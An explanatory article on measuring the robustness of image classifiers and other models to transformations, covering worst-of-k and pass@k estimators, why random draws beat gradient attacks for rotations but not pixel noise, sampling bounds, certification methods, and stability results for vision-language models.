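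*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced the selection formula to estimate pass@k in code generation. It also warns against the shortcut of raising the observed failure rate to the power k and subtracting the result from 1, which consistently underestimates pass@k. In a worst-of-k test, the equivalent shortcut, (1 − c/n)^k, overestimates accuracy. If an image has p = 0.1, its true chance of being classified correctly on all ten draws is 34.9%. With 20 stored draws, the shortcut gives 43.2% on average, while the selection formula gives 34.9%.

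*τ-bench* (2024), a test for customer-service agents, uses the formula as worst-of-k does, to estimate the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. Its measure, pass^k, is that chance averaged over the tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark for agents in business workflows with 20 attempts per task, reports the shortcut instead, because the unbiased estimate is zero for every task with fewer than k successes. The shortcut is a poor choice for worst-of-k on thousands of images, because the zeros average out over the test set but the shortcut's bias doesn't.

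Storing more than k draws per image reduces the noise. With exactly k draws, the estimate for each image is either 0 or 1. For an image with p = 0.05 and k = 10, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.49 with 10 stored draws and about 0.14 with 100. The extra draws matter a lot on a small test set but hardly at all on one with 10,000 images, where averaging over the images already reduces the standard deviation with 10 draws to half a percentage point.

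*Bank-World* (2026) shows two such curves for agents that each made eight attempts at 25 banking tasks. For an agent built on a Claude Opus model, the share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed was 33% at k = 2, 27% at k = 4 and 24% at k = 8. For one built on a Gemini model, it was 24%, 13% and 0%. The first curve is levelling off because the Opus agent succeeded on all eight attempts at six of the tasks, while the Gemini agent did so on none. A tester who stopped at k = 2 would have seen a gap of less than 10 points instead of 24.

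Even the first curve may fall further. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that an event can have a nonzero probability even if it never occurs in the recorded attempts. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) took problems that a language model had failed 128 times out of 128 and drew 128 new attempts for each. The new attempts solved about 19.5% of these problems. An image that has survived 128 random transformations may likewise have a small p that another 128 could reveal.

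### How far can one extrapolate?

The selection formula works only for k up to n. Estimating accuracy for larger k requires guessing how many images have failures too rare to appear reliably in n draws but common enough to appear in k. These are roughly the images with a failure probability p between 1/k and 1/n.

A forecast of worst-of-775 accuracy from ten draws depends on how many of the images that survive all ten have a small but nonzero p, and ten draws give little information about that. An image with p = 0.01 survives ten draws about 90% of the time, so it is hard to distinguish from an image that never fails, but it survives 775 draws less than 0.1% of the time.

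The MNIST figures show how large the resulting error can be. If 69.6% of the digits never fail and all the others have p = 0.19, the random and worst-of-10 accuracies match the published values exactly, as they do under the Beta fit. At k = 5 this alternative predicts 80.2% and the Beta fit predicts 81.4%. At k = 775 the predictions are 69.6% for the alternative and 30.0% for the Beta fit. The grid gave 26.0%, so the Beta fit was much closer, but no one could have known that in advance from the two fitted accuracies.

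Even an unlimited number of images would not solve the problem. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that n draws per image determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ. The average of (1 − p)^k can be calculated from the first k of these, so the draws determine it for k up to n. For larger k, except in special cases, several distributions of p fit the same results perfectly but give different curves.

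They measured the ambiguity using public data in which two versions of the language model Llama 3 attempted each problem 10,000 times. For each set of problems, they calculated the range of shares that could remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, given the results of only 16 or 64 attempts. They assumed an unlimited supply of similar problems, so the ranges don't include ordinary sampling error.

| Problems and model | Compatible with 16 attempts | Compatible with 64 attempts | From all 10,000 attempts |
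|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, 8B model | 0.09–16.8% | 6.6–6.8% | 6.7% |
| Competition mathematics, 70B model | 0.003–7.6% | 3.1–3.2% | 3.1% |
| School mathematics, 70B model | 0.21–0.48% | 0.21% | 0.21% |
| Programming contests, 70B model | 50–78% | 71% | 71% |

The compatible values for the larger model on competition mathematics differ by a factor of about 2,600 with 16 attempts per item, but every range is narrow with 64. A moderate increase in attempts can therefore help far more than any choice of curve, although a real test set of a hundred or so items would add considerable sampling error to these ranges.

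A Beta fit can also be badly wrong when the hard items do not follow a smooth distribution. In the school mathematics set, the model solved one problem in 13 of 10,000 attempts and every other problem more than 20% of the time. A Beta distribution fitted to the results of 64 attempts predicted that 0.001% would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, which was too low by a factor of about 200. On the two competition sets, the same method overestimated the unsolved share by a third to two fifths. The fit could be wrong in the same way for an image classifier with one small, isolated group of images that rarely fail.

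Still, some forecasting methods are better than others. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, compared several on similar data, again treating the results of 10,000 attempts per problem as the truth. The common method, which plots pass@k against k on logarithmic axes and extends a straight line, did worst and often predicted success rates above 100%. The points on such a plot are not independent, because they all come from the same attempts, and they are not equally precise. The line may also be fitted to values of k too small for the power law to hold.

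Their own method fits a Beta distribution directly to the counts of successes and attempts, and its estimates were the most accurate across the models and datasets they tried. It also makes most of its attempts on the problems with the fewest successes so far. They show that, for a simple estimator of pass@k, the most useful problems to sample are those with a success probability p near 1/(2k). For a worst-of-775 forecast, this would mean images that fail about once in 1,550 draws.

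A tester with spare computation should therefore use it on the images that have not failed yet. Singh and Singh caution that such uneven sampling needs its own statistical treatment and does not by itself remove the ambiguity. Kazdan and colleagues could test their forecasts only down to probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 because their data went no further.

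## Why do random draws beat gradient search for rotations but not for pixel noise?

Rotations and shifts together have only three parameters, and the loss rises and falls many times as they vary. A first-order attack, which follows the gradient of the loss uphill, tends to stop at the nearest low peak, while ten random draws test ten different places. Pixel noise has thousands of parameters, and the loss is nearly linear over small distances, so the gradient points almost exactly toward the worst case. A random draw almost never points in that direction.

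### Two hundred gradient steps against ten draws

Engstrom and colleagues ran both searches on 13 models. Each step of the first-order attack moved by up to 1% of the range. Yang and colleagues, who copied the setting, give this as 0.3 degrees and 0.03 pixels. Two hundred full steps add up to 60 degrees, so the attack had enough steps to reach any angle in the range.

The table shows accuracy under each search for seven of the models. The "pixel-trained" models were trained on pixel-bounded perturbations, in which each pixel's value may change by at most a small fixed amount.

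| Model | One random draw | 200 gradient steps | Ten random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 94.2% | 79.8% | 73.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 60.9% | 62.7% | 20.1% |
| ImageNet, standard | 63.4% | 63.1% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 90.9% | 85.9% | 79.9% |
| ImageNet, augmented | 68.6% | 66.1% | 50.6% |
| MNIST, pixel-trained | 88.0% | 81.2% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-10, pixel-trained | 58.3% | 33.2% | 19.4% |

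Ten draws found more failures than the first-order attack on all 13 models. On the standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, the attack did about as well as a single random draw. It started from a random draw, so its 200 steps gained essentially nothing. The attack also takes far more computation, since it runs the model 200 times and calculates a gradient after each run, while ten draws take only ten runs.

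The comparison slightly favours random search, which had ten starting points while the gradient attack had one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, reports that at least ten random starts work well for attacks of this kind. A gradient attack with ten starts that also checked the starting points could never do worse than ten draws. But it would need 2,000 steps, and on the standard CIFAR-10 model most of the failures it found would probably be at the starting points.

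Yang and colleagues saw the same weakness. One of their CIFAR-10 models had a natural accuracy of 91.8% and a grid accuracy of 69.7%, but scored 89.9% against a first-order attack. The attack lowered accuracy by about 2 points, compared with 22 for the grid. On CIFAR-100, the drops were 3 and 31 points. These models had trained on transformations found by gradient search, which is more useful in training than in testing. In training, the search took only five steps and moved at most 1.5 degrees. If the test used the same setting, the attack barely left its starting point, and the result is weaker evidence than the 200-step comparison.

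Theau and Ducoffe (2026) found similar results on aircraft landing images in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*. They tested a system in which a neural network finds the four corners of a runway and a geometric solver uses them to calculate the aircraft's position. They counted an error of more than 1,000 metres as a failure. On 100 images, a first-order attack over camera rotation did no better than random search, and it did worse when they also varied the contrast.

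They attribute the result to local peaks in the error. The solver may also have contributed, because they had to replace the usual one with a version that has gradients. The two solvers had similar median errors (5.9% and 6.8%) on 1,000 images, but the replacement had such large errors on some images that its mean error was 59%.

### Why gradient steps get stuck

Suppose rotations can range from −30 to 30 degrees, and the model gets one image wrong only between 10 and 16 degrees. The loss also has a low peak at −8 degrees, where the model is less sure but still right. A gradient search that starts at −5 degrees climbs to −8 and stays there, because any small step from the peak lowers the loss.

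Gradient search succeeds only if it starts in the failing patch or on a slope that leads up to it. The patch covers 6 of the 60 degrees, so one random draw hits it 10% of the time. If the slopes cover another 6 degrees, gradient search from one random start succeeds 20% of the time. At least one of ten random draws hits the patch 65% of the time.

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for a few images from each dataset against the rotation angle and the sideways shift. The plots contain many local peaks with low loss. MNIST has fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the slope is too small to guide the attack much. That may be why gradient steps lowered accuracy on MNIST, from 94% to 80%, but not on the standard photograph models.

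They had an even larger effect on the pixel-trained CIFAR-10 model, where accuracy fell from 58% to 33%. Training on pixel-bounded perturbations may have smoothed the loss. But on an MNIST model with the same kind of training, the attack was much weaker than ten random draws, so smoothing can't be the whole explanation.

Part of the roughness probably comes from the way convolutional networks shrink an image as they process it, for example by keeping only every second position. If the image moves by one pixel, different details fall on the positions that the network keeps. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) shows the effect on a video, where a network's predictions jump from frame to frame. The standard remedy is to blur before each reduction, but the paper gives an example in which even an ideal blur fails because the network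 sets negative values to zero, as most of these networks do.

Gradient search has similar trouble with the poses of three-dimensional objects. *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) searched for poses of familiar objects that fool a classifier, and found that the gradients from its image-rendering software were relatively noisy. In preliminary experiments, estimating the gradients from small finite changes of pose made the search more stable and more effective. One would expect this if the loss has fine ripples on top of a broader slope, since comparing points some distance apart partly averages the ripples out.

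Local peaks matter less when there are many parameters, because an attack gets stuck only at a point that is a peak in every direction. This happens easily with three parameters, but with thousands, some direction usually still leads upwards. Engstrom and colleagues also suspect that the peaks are such an obstacle here because the dimension is low. They contrast this with pixel-bounded perturbations, for which earlier work found that first-order attacks consistently reach high losses.

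### Why random draws fail on pixel noise

For small changes to the pixels, treat the loss as a straight slope. With x for the image, δ for the change and g for the gradient,

$$\ell(x+\delta)\;\approx\;\ell(x)+g\cdot\delta$$

Suppose instead that δ is random, and each of the d pixel values changes by an independent normal amount with standard deviation σ. The rise in loss, g·δ, is then also normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. If we take this standard deviation as one unit, a typical draw raises or lowers the loss by about one unit, however many pixels the image has.

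An adversary can do much better with a change of the same length. The random change has a length of about σ√d, and pointing all of it along the gradient raises the loss by σ√d‖g‖, or √d units. So the two searches compare as follows:

$$\text{best of } k \text{ draws, on average} \;\le\; \sqrt{2\ln k}\ \text{units} \qquad\qquad \text{adversary} \;=\; \sqrt{d}\ \text{units}$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072 and the adversary gains 55.4 units. The best of ten random draws gains 1.54 units on average, less than 3% of that. The best of a million gains at most 5.3 units on average, less than 10%. Matching the adversary would take about e^1536 draws, a 668-digit number found by setting 2 ln k equal to d.

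The gap is nearly as large for pixel-bounded perturbations. The adversary moves every pixel value by the full amount in the direction that raises the loss, while a random draw can choose each direction at random. If the entries of the gradient are roughly normally distributed, the adversary gains √(2d/π), or about 44 units, and the best of ten draws gains 3.5% of that.

With d = 3, the same formula gives the adversary a gain of only √3, or about 1.7 units, which 15 random draws match on average. So even if the loss were a smooth slope in the angle and shifts, following the gradient would have little advantage over 15 guesses. This figure is only a guide, because rotations and shifts come from fixed ranges and not from a normal distribution. Random draws do well on rotations because there are so few parameters to search, while the rough loss makes gradient search do badly.

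Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a closely related result about distances. To alter a classifier's answer, a change in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the shortest change in any direction that would alter it, up to a constant factor and with high probability. An adversary who can use only m randomly chosen directions and their combinations needs a change about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one.

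The theorem is simplest for linear classifiers, whose boundaries between classes are flat. It extends to neural networks if their boundaries curve little enough. To test this, Fawzi and colleagues measured the distances on four networks, averaging over 1,000 images for each. For an adversary limited to 1% of the dimensions, the formula predicts changes 10 times as long as the shortest, and the measured averages were between 10.4 and 11. However, the permitted curvature shrinks with the share of dimensions, and the measurements stopped at 1%, so they support the formula less directly for a single random direction.

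The theorem also shows that an adversary needs little gradient information to beat sampling. One percent of 3,072 dimensions is about 31. On the straight slope above, an adversary limited to 31 random directions gains √31, or about 5.6 units, which exceeds the gain from a million random draws.

### Random sampling as a check on gradient attacks

Researchers often test a defence by running a first-order attack and reporting the accuracy that remains, which can badly overstate robustness. For example, a defence that rounds pixel values before classification makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so the attack can fail even though harmful changes still exist.

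In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. They designed attacks that worked around the problem, and broke six completely and one partially.

They list random sampling as one way to recognise such cases. If a tester tries 100,000 or more random points within the allowed changes and finds a failure that the first-order attack missed, something is wrong with the attack. The failure is real regardless of how it was found, so the accuracy under the first-order attack is higher than the true worst-case accuracy.

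*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests taking about a hundred images and trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each, starting with large changes. Whenever a change fools the model, the tester looks only for smaller ones. The paper also advises comparing attacks image by image. Suppose a first-order attack fools the model on 40 of 100 images and random sampling fools it on 10. The first-order attack succeeds more often, as expected, but if it missed 5 of those 10 images, the model can be fooled on at least 45 and the first-order attack needs work.

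For pixel noise, the check is informative only when it finds something. On the straight slope above, the best of 100,000 draws gains on average at most 4.8 of the adversary's 55.4 units, so most models that are vulnerable would pass. If random sampling does beat a first-order attack, the attack must be missing a great deal.

More elaborate searches can find small pixel changes that cause errors, even without gradient descent. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) found that their randomised attack reduced accuracy about as much as the leading gradient methods in some cases and significantly more in others.

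With rotations and shifts, the check fails even on ordinary models that have no defence. Random draws beat the first-order attack there because the loss is naturally rough in those three parameters. A tester who sees this pattern should therefore conclude that the attack is inadequate, but not that the model hides its gradients. With so few parameters, a grid search can replace the attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends random rotations and shifts as an extra test for general-purpose defences partly for this reason, provided that the defence did not train on them.

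### Searches that use earlier answers

A tester without gradients can do better than independent draws by using each result to choose the next try. For pixel changes, if the loss is linear in the pixel values, the tester can change one value at a time, measure the change in loss, and recover the full gradient for a CIFAR-10 image in a little over 3,000 runs. Independent draws would need e^1536. Real attacks of this kind are less efficient, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that more than 100,000 runs is not unusual. Engstrom and colleagues offer their ten draws as a baseline for such attacks.

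*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents GeoRobust, an adaptive search over geometric changes. It treats the allowed ranges as a box with the unchanged image at the centre, cuts the box into thirds along each parameter, and runs the model at the centre of each new piece. The search tracks the margin, which is the model's score for the true label minus its highest score for any other label. A negative margin means a wrong answer. In each round, the search divides the pieces that could still contain the lowest margin. These are the pieces whose margin at the centre is low for their size. Large pieces can qualify with a higher margin because the margin has more room to fall within them. The search can therefore leave a local minimum that would trap a first-order attack.

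Wang and colleagues compared GeoRobust with independent draws and a grid on an ImageNet classifier with 74% natural accuracy. With only rotations of up to 20 degrees, all three methods lowered accuracy to 58%. When they added shifts and changes of size, for a total of four parameters, GeoRobust lowered accuracy to 46% after about 1,300 runs per image. A grid of 100,000 points also lowered it to 46%, and 8,000 independent draws lowered it to 49%.

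GeoRobust's figure is not quite comparable with the others, because it counts an image as robust only if an estimate of the lowest possible margin is positive, and some images may fail that test without any wrong answer. In a separate benchmark of a network with the same design, accuracy was 54% when only wrong answers counted and 31% under the stricter rule. In the first comparison, GeoRobust's figure agreed with the large grid's, which suggests that the stricter rule made little difference there.

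On the landing images, Theau and Ducoffe found that GeoRobust caused more failures than either random search or the first-order attack at every range of rotation they tried. With rotations of up to 10 degrees and moderate contrast changes, GeoRobust raised the median position error above 1,000 metres within two seconds per image, while the first-order attack levelled off at about 500 metres.

The advantage depends on having few parameters. Wang and colleagues prove that GeoRobust eventually finds the lowest margin if the margin changes continuously, but halving the guaranteed error can take 2^n times as many rounds for n parameters. That means 8 times as many for three parameters and 16 for four, and it makes the search impractical for 3,072 pixel values. Unlike with independent draws, the share of an adaptive search's tries that fail doesn't estimate the failure fraction, because the search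 concentrates its tries where the margin is low.

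## What does surviving k draws prove?

If a model gets an image right on ten random draws, we can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 26% of the transformations in the family make it fail on that image. Ruling out a failure fraction of 5% takes 59 draws, and ruling out 1% takes 299. No number of random draws can show that an image has no failures.

### The bound for one image

Suppose an image has a failure fraction of at least ε. It then survives k independent draws with probability at most (1 − ε)^k. If that probability is δ or less, a tester who sees the image survive can reject such a large failure fraction with confidence 1 − δ. Solving for k gives

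$$(1-\varepsilon)^k \le \delta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad k \;\ge\; \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

At 95% confidence and for small ε, this is about 3/ε, so k clean draws limit the failure fraction to roughly 3/k.

| Draws survived | Upper limit on p at 95% confidence | Chance that an image with p = 1% survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 59 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
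| 299 | 1% | 5% |
| 775 | 0.4% | 0.04% |

The confidence level is a property of the procedure, and it can mislead when someone applies it to thousands of images at once. If 10,000 images all have p = 26%, about 490 of them will survive ten draws, and the claim that p is below 26% will be false for every one. A tester who wants the limit to hold for every image at once can divide δ by the number of images. For 10,000 images, this raises the number of draws about fourfold, from 59 to 238 for a limit of 5% and from 299 to 1,215 for a limit of 1%. The increase is this small because k grows with the logarithm of 1/δ.

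The draws must also be new to the model. If developers fix the failures they found on a stored set of draws and then test on the same set, the bound no longer applies.

### Where the bound comes from

The formula comes from control engineering. An engineer may want a controller to keep a machine stable for every possible value of an uncertain quantity, such as the weight of a load. Chen and Zhou explain in *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control* (2008) that many such worst-case problems are NP-hard, meaning no efficient exact method is known, and that worst-case measures can be too cautious.

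In the 1990s, Tempo, Bai and Dabbene worked out in *Probabilistic robustness analysis* how many random samples would be enough, and the number was far smaller than classical results suggested. According to Chen and Zhou, Khargonekar and Tikku derived such a bound independently.

The engineers' version covers any quantity that depends on random settings, including a model's loss. With confidence 1 − δ, at most a fraction ε of the settings give a higher loss than the worst of the k draws. The required k is the same as above, and this bound holds whether or not the image survived.

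The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, so 59 draws give the same limit for three parameters as for the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. But the limit is a poor measure of robustness to an adversary. With pixel noise, a model can be easy to fool on an image whose failure fraction is close to zero, because an adversary can use the gradient to find the rare harmful changes.

### The worst draw as a quantile

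The transformations of an image can be ranked by loss on a scale from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Random draws land uniformly on this scale, and k draws divide it into k + 1 gaps of equal average length. The worst draw therefore falls, on average, at the k/(k + 1) quantile. For ten draws this is about the 91st percentile, so on average about 9% of the transformations have a higher loss.

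This is only an average. All k draws fall below the t quantile with probability t^k, so the worst of ten lands below the 74th percentile in one run out of twenty. That percentile leaves 26% of the family above it, as in the table. The calculation assumes that the loss varies continuously. Chen and Zhou prove that if many settings share the same loss, the bound still holds but may be stricter than necessary.

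Results from Rice and colleagues show that a high quantile of the loss may still be far below the maximum. They average the loss raised to a power q, then take the q-th root. At q = 1,000, an estimate from 500 plain random draws is within 1% of the highest loss among those draws, because averaging lowers the result by at most a factor of 500^(1/1000), or about 1.006. For a standard CIFAR-10 model and pixel-bounded perturbations, this estimate was 1.2, while a gradient attack reached 18.1. Plain draws do badly because a few very high losses dominate the average at large q, and random sampling seldom finds them. The researchers' alternative, path sampling, moves step by step towards transformations with higher loss and gave an estimate of 5.0. For flips, crops, small rotations and changes of size, the estimate was 3.9 from plain draws and 4.9 from path sampling, compared with 5.6 for the highest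 losses found during the search. Path sampling had an advantage in this second comparison because it took 20 steps for every sample it kept. Even so, random draws reached about 70% of the highest known loss for these transformations, which have few parameters, but only 7% for pixel perturbations, which have thousands.

### An upper bound on worst-case accuracy

If a model gets an image right under every transformation in the family, it will also get it right under any k draws from that family. Worst-of-k accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy on the same images, as is the accuracy measured by any other search over the family.

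The grid results of Engstrom and colleagues show how loose the bound can be. Among the images that survived ten draws, at least 34% failed somewhere on the grid for the standard ImageNet model, 65% for the standard MNIST model and 86% for the standard CIFAR-10 model. The share was 98% for the MNIST model trained on pixel-bounded perturbations. Random augmentation lowered the CIFAR-10 share to 26%.

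If every model's bound were equally loose, worst-of-k would at least rank models correctly. But the looseness varies, and the order can change with the strength of the search. Here are two CIFAR-10 models from the same experiments:

| Model | Natural | Random | Worst-of-10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| Pixel-trained | 80.2% | 58.3% | 19.4% | 6.0% |

The standard model leads by 12 points on unchanged images and by less than one point on the worst of ten draws, but it trails on the grid. A tester who stopped at ten draws would have picked the standard model, even though its grid accuracy is less than half the other model's.

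The evidence for this reversal is weak, though. On 10,000 test images, a difference of 0.7 points could easily be chance, so the ten-draw result is effectively a tie. The grid result depends on the uncertain 2.8% figure. With the 8% from the 2017 version, the standard model would do better on the grid too.

A comparison across datasets gives a clearer example. The standard MNIST model beats the standard ImageNet model on the worst of ten draws, 73.3% to 47.8%, but loses to it on the grid, 26.0% to 31.4%. These models do different tasks, but the same reversal could happen between two models for one task. Ten draws mostly catch images that fail under many transformations, while the grid also catches many that fail under only a few. A model with many images of the second kind will look better at small k than under a full search.

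### Searching harder with the same budget

With three parameters, a tester could test each image on 775 random draws or on the 775-point grid. If the model survives all the random draws, the fraction of the family on which it fails is at most about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. The grid gives no such probability bound, but it is sure to catch any box-shaped region of failures at least as wide as the grid spacing, which is 2 degrees of rotation and 1.5 pixels of shift along each axis. The smallest such box fills about 0.2% of the family, and 775 random draws would miss it about 20% of the time. The grid can miss a region that is thinner than the grid spacing in one direction, even if it is long in the others.

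An optimiser such as GeoRobust can also estimate how much worse the true worst case might be than the worst it has found. Wang and colleagues take the piece of the search space where the lowest margin was found and multiply the distance from its centre to its farthest corner by the steepest slope seen so far. They subtract this from the lowest margin, and if the result is still positive, they count the image as verified.

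This is weaker than a proof, because the margin may fall more steeply somewhere the search did not cover. Still, the gap between the share of images that survive the search and the share that pass the stricter test indicates how much doubt the search leaves about a model's worst case. Wang and colleagues tested 18 ImageNet classifiers with rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and size changes of up to 10%. For ResNet152, a large convolutional network, 53.8% of the images survived the search and 46.2% passed the stricter test. For Swin, a transformer network for images, the figures were 34.6% and 13.2%, so the search left far more doubt about Swin.

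The search is also fast. For an ImageNet network, it took 2.4 seconds per image for one parameter and 4.5 seconds for four. On CIFAR-10, with only rotations of up to 30 degrees, the search and a fine grid both gave a verified accuracy of 66.4%.

### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no transformation in the family changes the model's correct answer. The share of images with a certificate is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, so it complements the upper bound from random draws:

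$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{worst-case accuracy} \;\le\; \text{worst-of-}k\text{ accuracy}$$

As an image rotates, the value of each pixel follows a curve. DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues published in 2019, encloses each curve between two straight lines. A verifier works out which answers the network could give for any pixel values between the lines, and if only the correct answer is possible, the image is certified. The lines also allow combinations of pixel values that no rotation produces, so the method can fail to certify an image even when no rotation makes the network fail.

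Tighter enclosures reduce this problem. In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) replace each line with two connected segments. On MNIST, for a network with 99.1% natural accuracy, they certified 92.9% of the images for a 30-degree rotation, up from 87.8% with DeepG. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of 2 degrees and a 2% shear (a slanting of the image), they certified 66.0%, up from 54.2%. Most of the CIFAR-10 gain came from a better verifier, since straight lines with that verifier reached 65.0%.

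These networks have only a few layers, and the transformations are small or split into small pieces. The MNIST result required ten separate problems of 3 degrees each. When Batten and colleagues had the verifier check a 10-degree rotation without splitting it, it certified 48% of 50 digits for a small convolutional network and found no failures. The other 52% remained undecided, so those images may still be robust. Surviving ten draws is also inconclusive, because the image may still be fragile.

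Transformation-specific smoothing (TSS) works on larger networks, but it changes the classifier. Li, Weber and colleagues, in *TSS*, run a network on many randomly altered copies of an image and return the most common answer. For rotations, the alteration is random noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel value. If the winning answer has a share of at least p_A of the votes, the vote can't change as long as the image moves by less than

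$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

where distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. With σ = 0.5 and 99% of the votes, R is about 1.16.

They calculate R at many angles across the range. They also calculate an upper limit M on the distance between any rotated image in the range and the nearest one they checked. If R is larger than M at every checked angle, the answer can't change at the angles in between.

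This method also relies on random sampling. Li and colleagues estimate the vote shares from up to 10,000 noisy copies per angle and accept a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate for each image. They divide this chance among the angles, as a tester can divide δ among the images of a test set. Sampling supports a much stronger conclusion here than in a worst-of-k test because the vote shares can't change abruptly when the image moves a little. An ordinary network's answer can change abruptly, so the network can fail at 14 degrees after succeeding at 0 and 30.

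For rotations of up to 30 degrees on ImageNet, Li and colleagues certified 30.4% of 500 test images, while 37.8% survived their attacks. The smoothed classifier's worst-case accuracy on these images is therefore between 30.4% and 37.8%, apart from the small chance that some certificates are wrong. On CIFAR-10, the range is 63.6% to 69.2%. DeepG certified 10.6% on CIFAR-10, using its own networks.

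Smoothing lowers natural accuracy, the share of unchanged images classified correctly. The smoothed ImageNet classifier scores 46.2%, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network of the same design. Halving the noise raises natural accuracy to 55.6% but lowers certified accuracy to 9.8%, and doubling it lowers both. The ordinary network also kept 37.0% accuracy under the strongest attack tested, almost as much as the smoothed one, so for rotations on ImageNet, smoothing mainly added the guarantee.

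Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) present Super-DeepG in *Certified geometric robustness*. The method certifies robustness to rotation, scaling, shearing and shifts. It runs on graphics processors and is faster and more precise than earlier methods.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) covers changes in camera position and angle. Its method certified 61% of MNIST cases and 69% of CIFAR-10 cases when the camera rolled around its line of sight by up to 5 degrees, but 5% and 10% when the camera pitched up or down within the same range. It certified nothing for networks that read traffic signs under any of the six camera movements, though it also ran out of time on 178 cases. A failure to certify can therefore still reflect the limits of the method as well as the network.

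### Is such a weak test worth reporting?

The main argument for worst-of-k is that it finds the failures people are most likely to meet. An image with a failure fraction of 0.1% fails a ten-draw test only 1% of the time, so most of the images that fail have much larger failure fractions. A worst-case search treats an image that fails at one angle in a thousand the same as an image that fails at one in three.

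The test also takes little compute, and the tester only needs to be able to query the model. Each failure it finds is a specific image that anyone can inspect. Certificates usually require access to the network's internals or, as with TSS, a different classifier.

The argument against worst-of-k evaluation is that readers mistake a high score for robustness. The pixel-trained MNIST model got 51.2% of digits right on all ten draws, but only 1.2% right at every point on the grid. Someone who saw only the first figure would think about half the digits were safe. The problem extends beyond rotations. When Li and colleagues changed the contrast and brightness of CIFAR-10 images, an ordinary network kept 21.0% accuracy under a random attack but only 9.6% under stronger ones.

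Rare failures also add up. If a model processes a million images, each with a failure fraction of 0.1%, it will make about a thousand errors that a ten-draw test would almost never have revealed. The failure fraction predicts how often the model will fail in use only if the tester samples transformations roughly as they occur in use. Suppose a model fails on an image only when it is rotated between 13.7 and 14.3 degrees. This interval is 1% of the range from −30 to 30, so the image will probably survive ten uniform draws, but a camera mounted at a tilt of 14 degrees would produce the failure every time.

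A low worst-of-k score is strong evidence that a model is fragile, but a high score is only weak evidence of robustness. When the transformations consist of two shifts and a rotation, a grid or an optimiser is practical, and a claim of robustness should rest on one of them. Random draws may be the only practical option when the model is behind a paid service or the family of transformations has too many parameters for a grid. The tester should then report the result with the upper limit it places on the fraction of transformations that make the model fail.

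### What a sound report states

A report should give the ranges of the transformations, k, the sampling distribution, the random seeds, and the accuracy at several values of k, such as 1, 10 and 100. Readers need both k and the distribution to interpret the bound, because 59 draws without a failure from a narrow bell curve around zero provide little evidence about the edges of the range.

Reporting accuracy at several values of k requires no extra draws, and it shows whether accuracy is still falling at the largest k and whether the ranking of two models changes as k increases.

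With the published seeds, others can repeat the test and give competing models identical draws, which removes some of the chance variation from a comparison. Repeating the test with new seeds shows how much the result still depends on the draws. For a score near 20%, the random choice of draws contributes a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points on 10,000 images and 1.8 points on 500. If developers have already used the published seeds to improve a model, the final test needs new ones.

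## Do newer models, and other kinds of change, show the same gap?

The gap between one small change and the worst of several also appears in newer models and with other kinds of change, including crops, colour shifts and the small differences between neighbouring video frames. The newest evidence comes from vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. For five open models, a typical small change altered 4% to 9% of the answers, but 23% to 52% of the images had at least one change that altered the answer. These studies mostly count changes of answer, which can also turn a wrong answer into a right one, so their totals need some conversion before they can be compared with the 2019 classifier results.

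### Small changes to a photograph

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, made the same 27 changes to every image: eight sideways shifts of 4 to 16 pixels, eight paddings or crops of the same sizes, three reductions to nine tenths of the size, two rotations of 30 degrees and six overlays of red text. The shifts were cyclic, so pixels that left one edge reappeared at the opposite edge.

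The results below are for NaturalBench, a set of 7,600 questions about ordinary photographs. The answers are short, such as yes or no. The two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered questions about only the first 560 images.

| Model | Changed images that flip | Images that flip at least once | Prediction if all images were equally fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 23% | 67% |
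| InternVL | 6% | 32% | 81% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 7% | 36% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 36% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9% | 52% | 92% |
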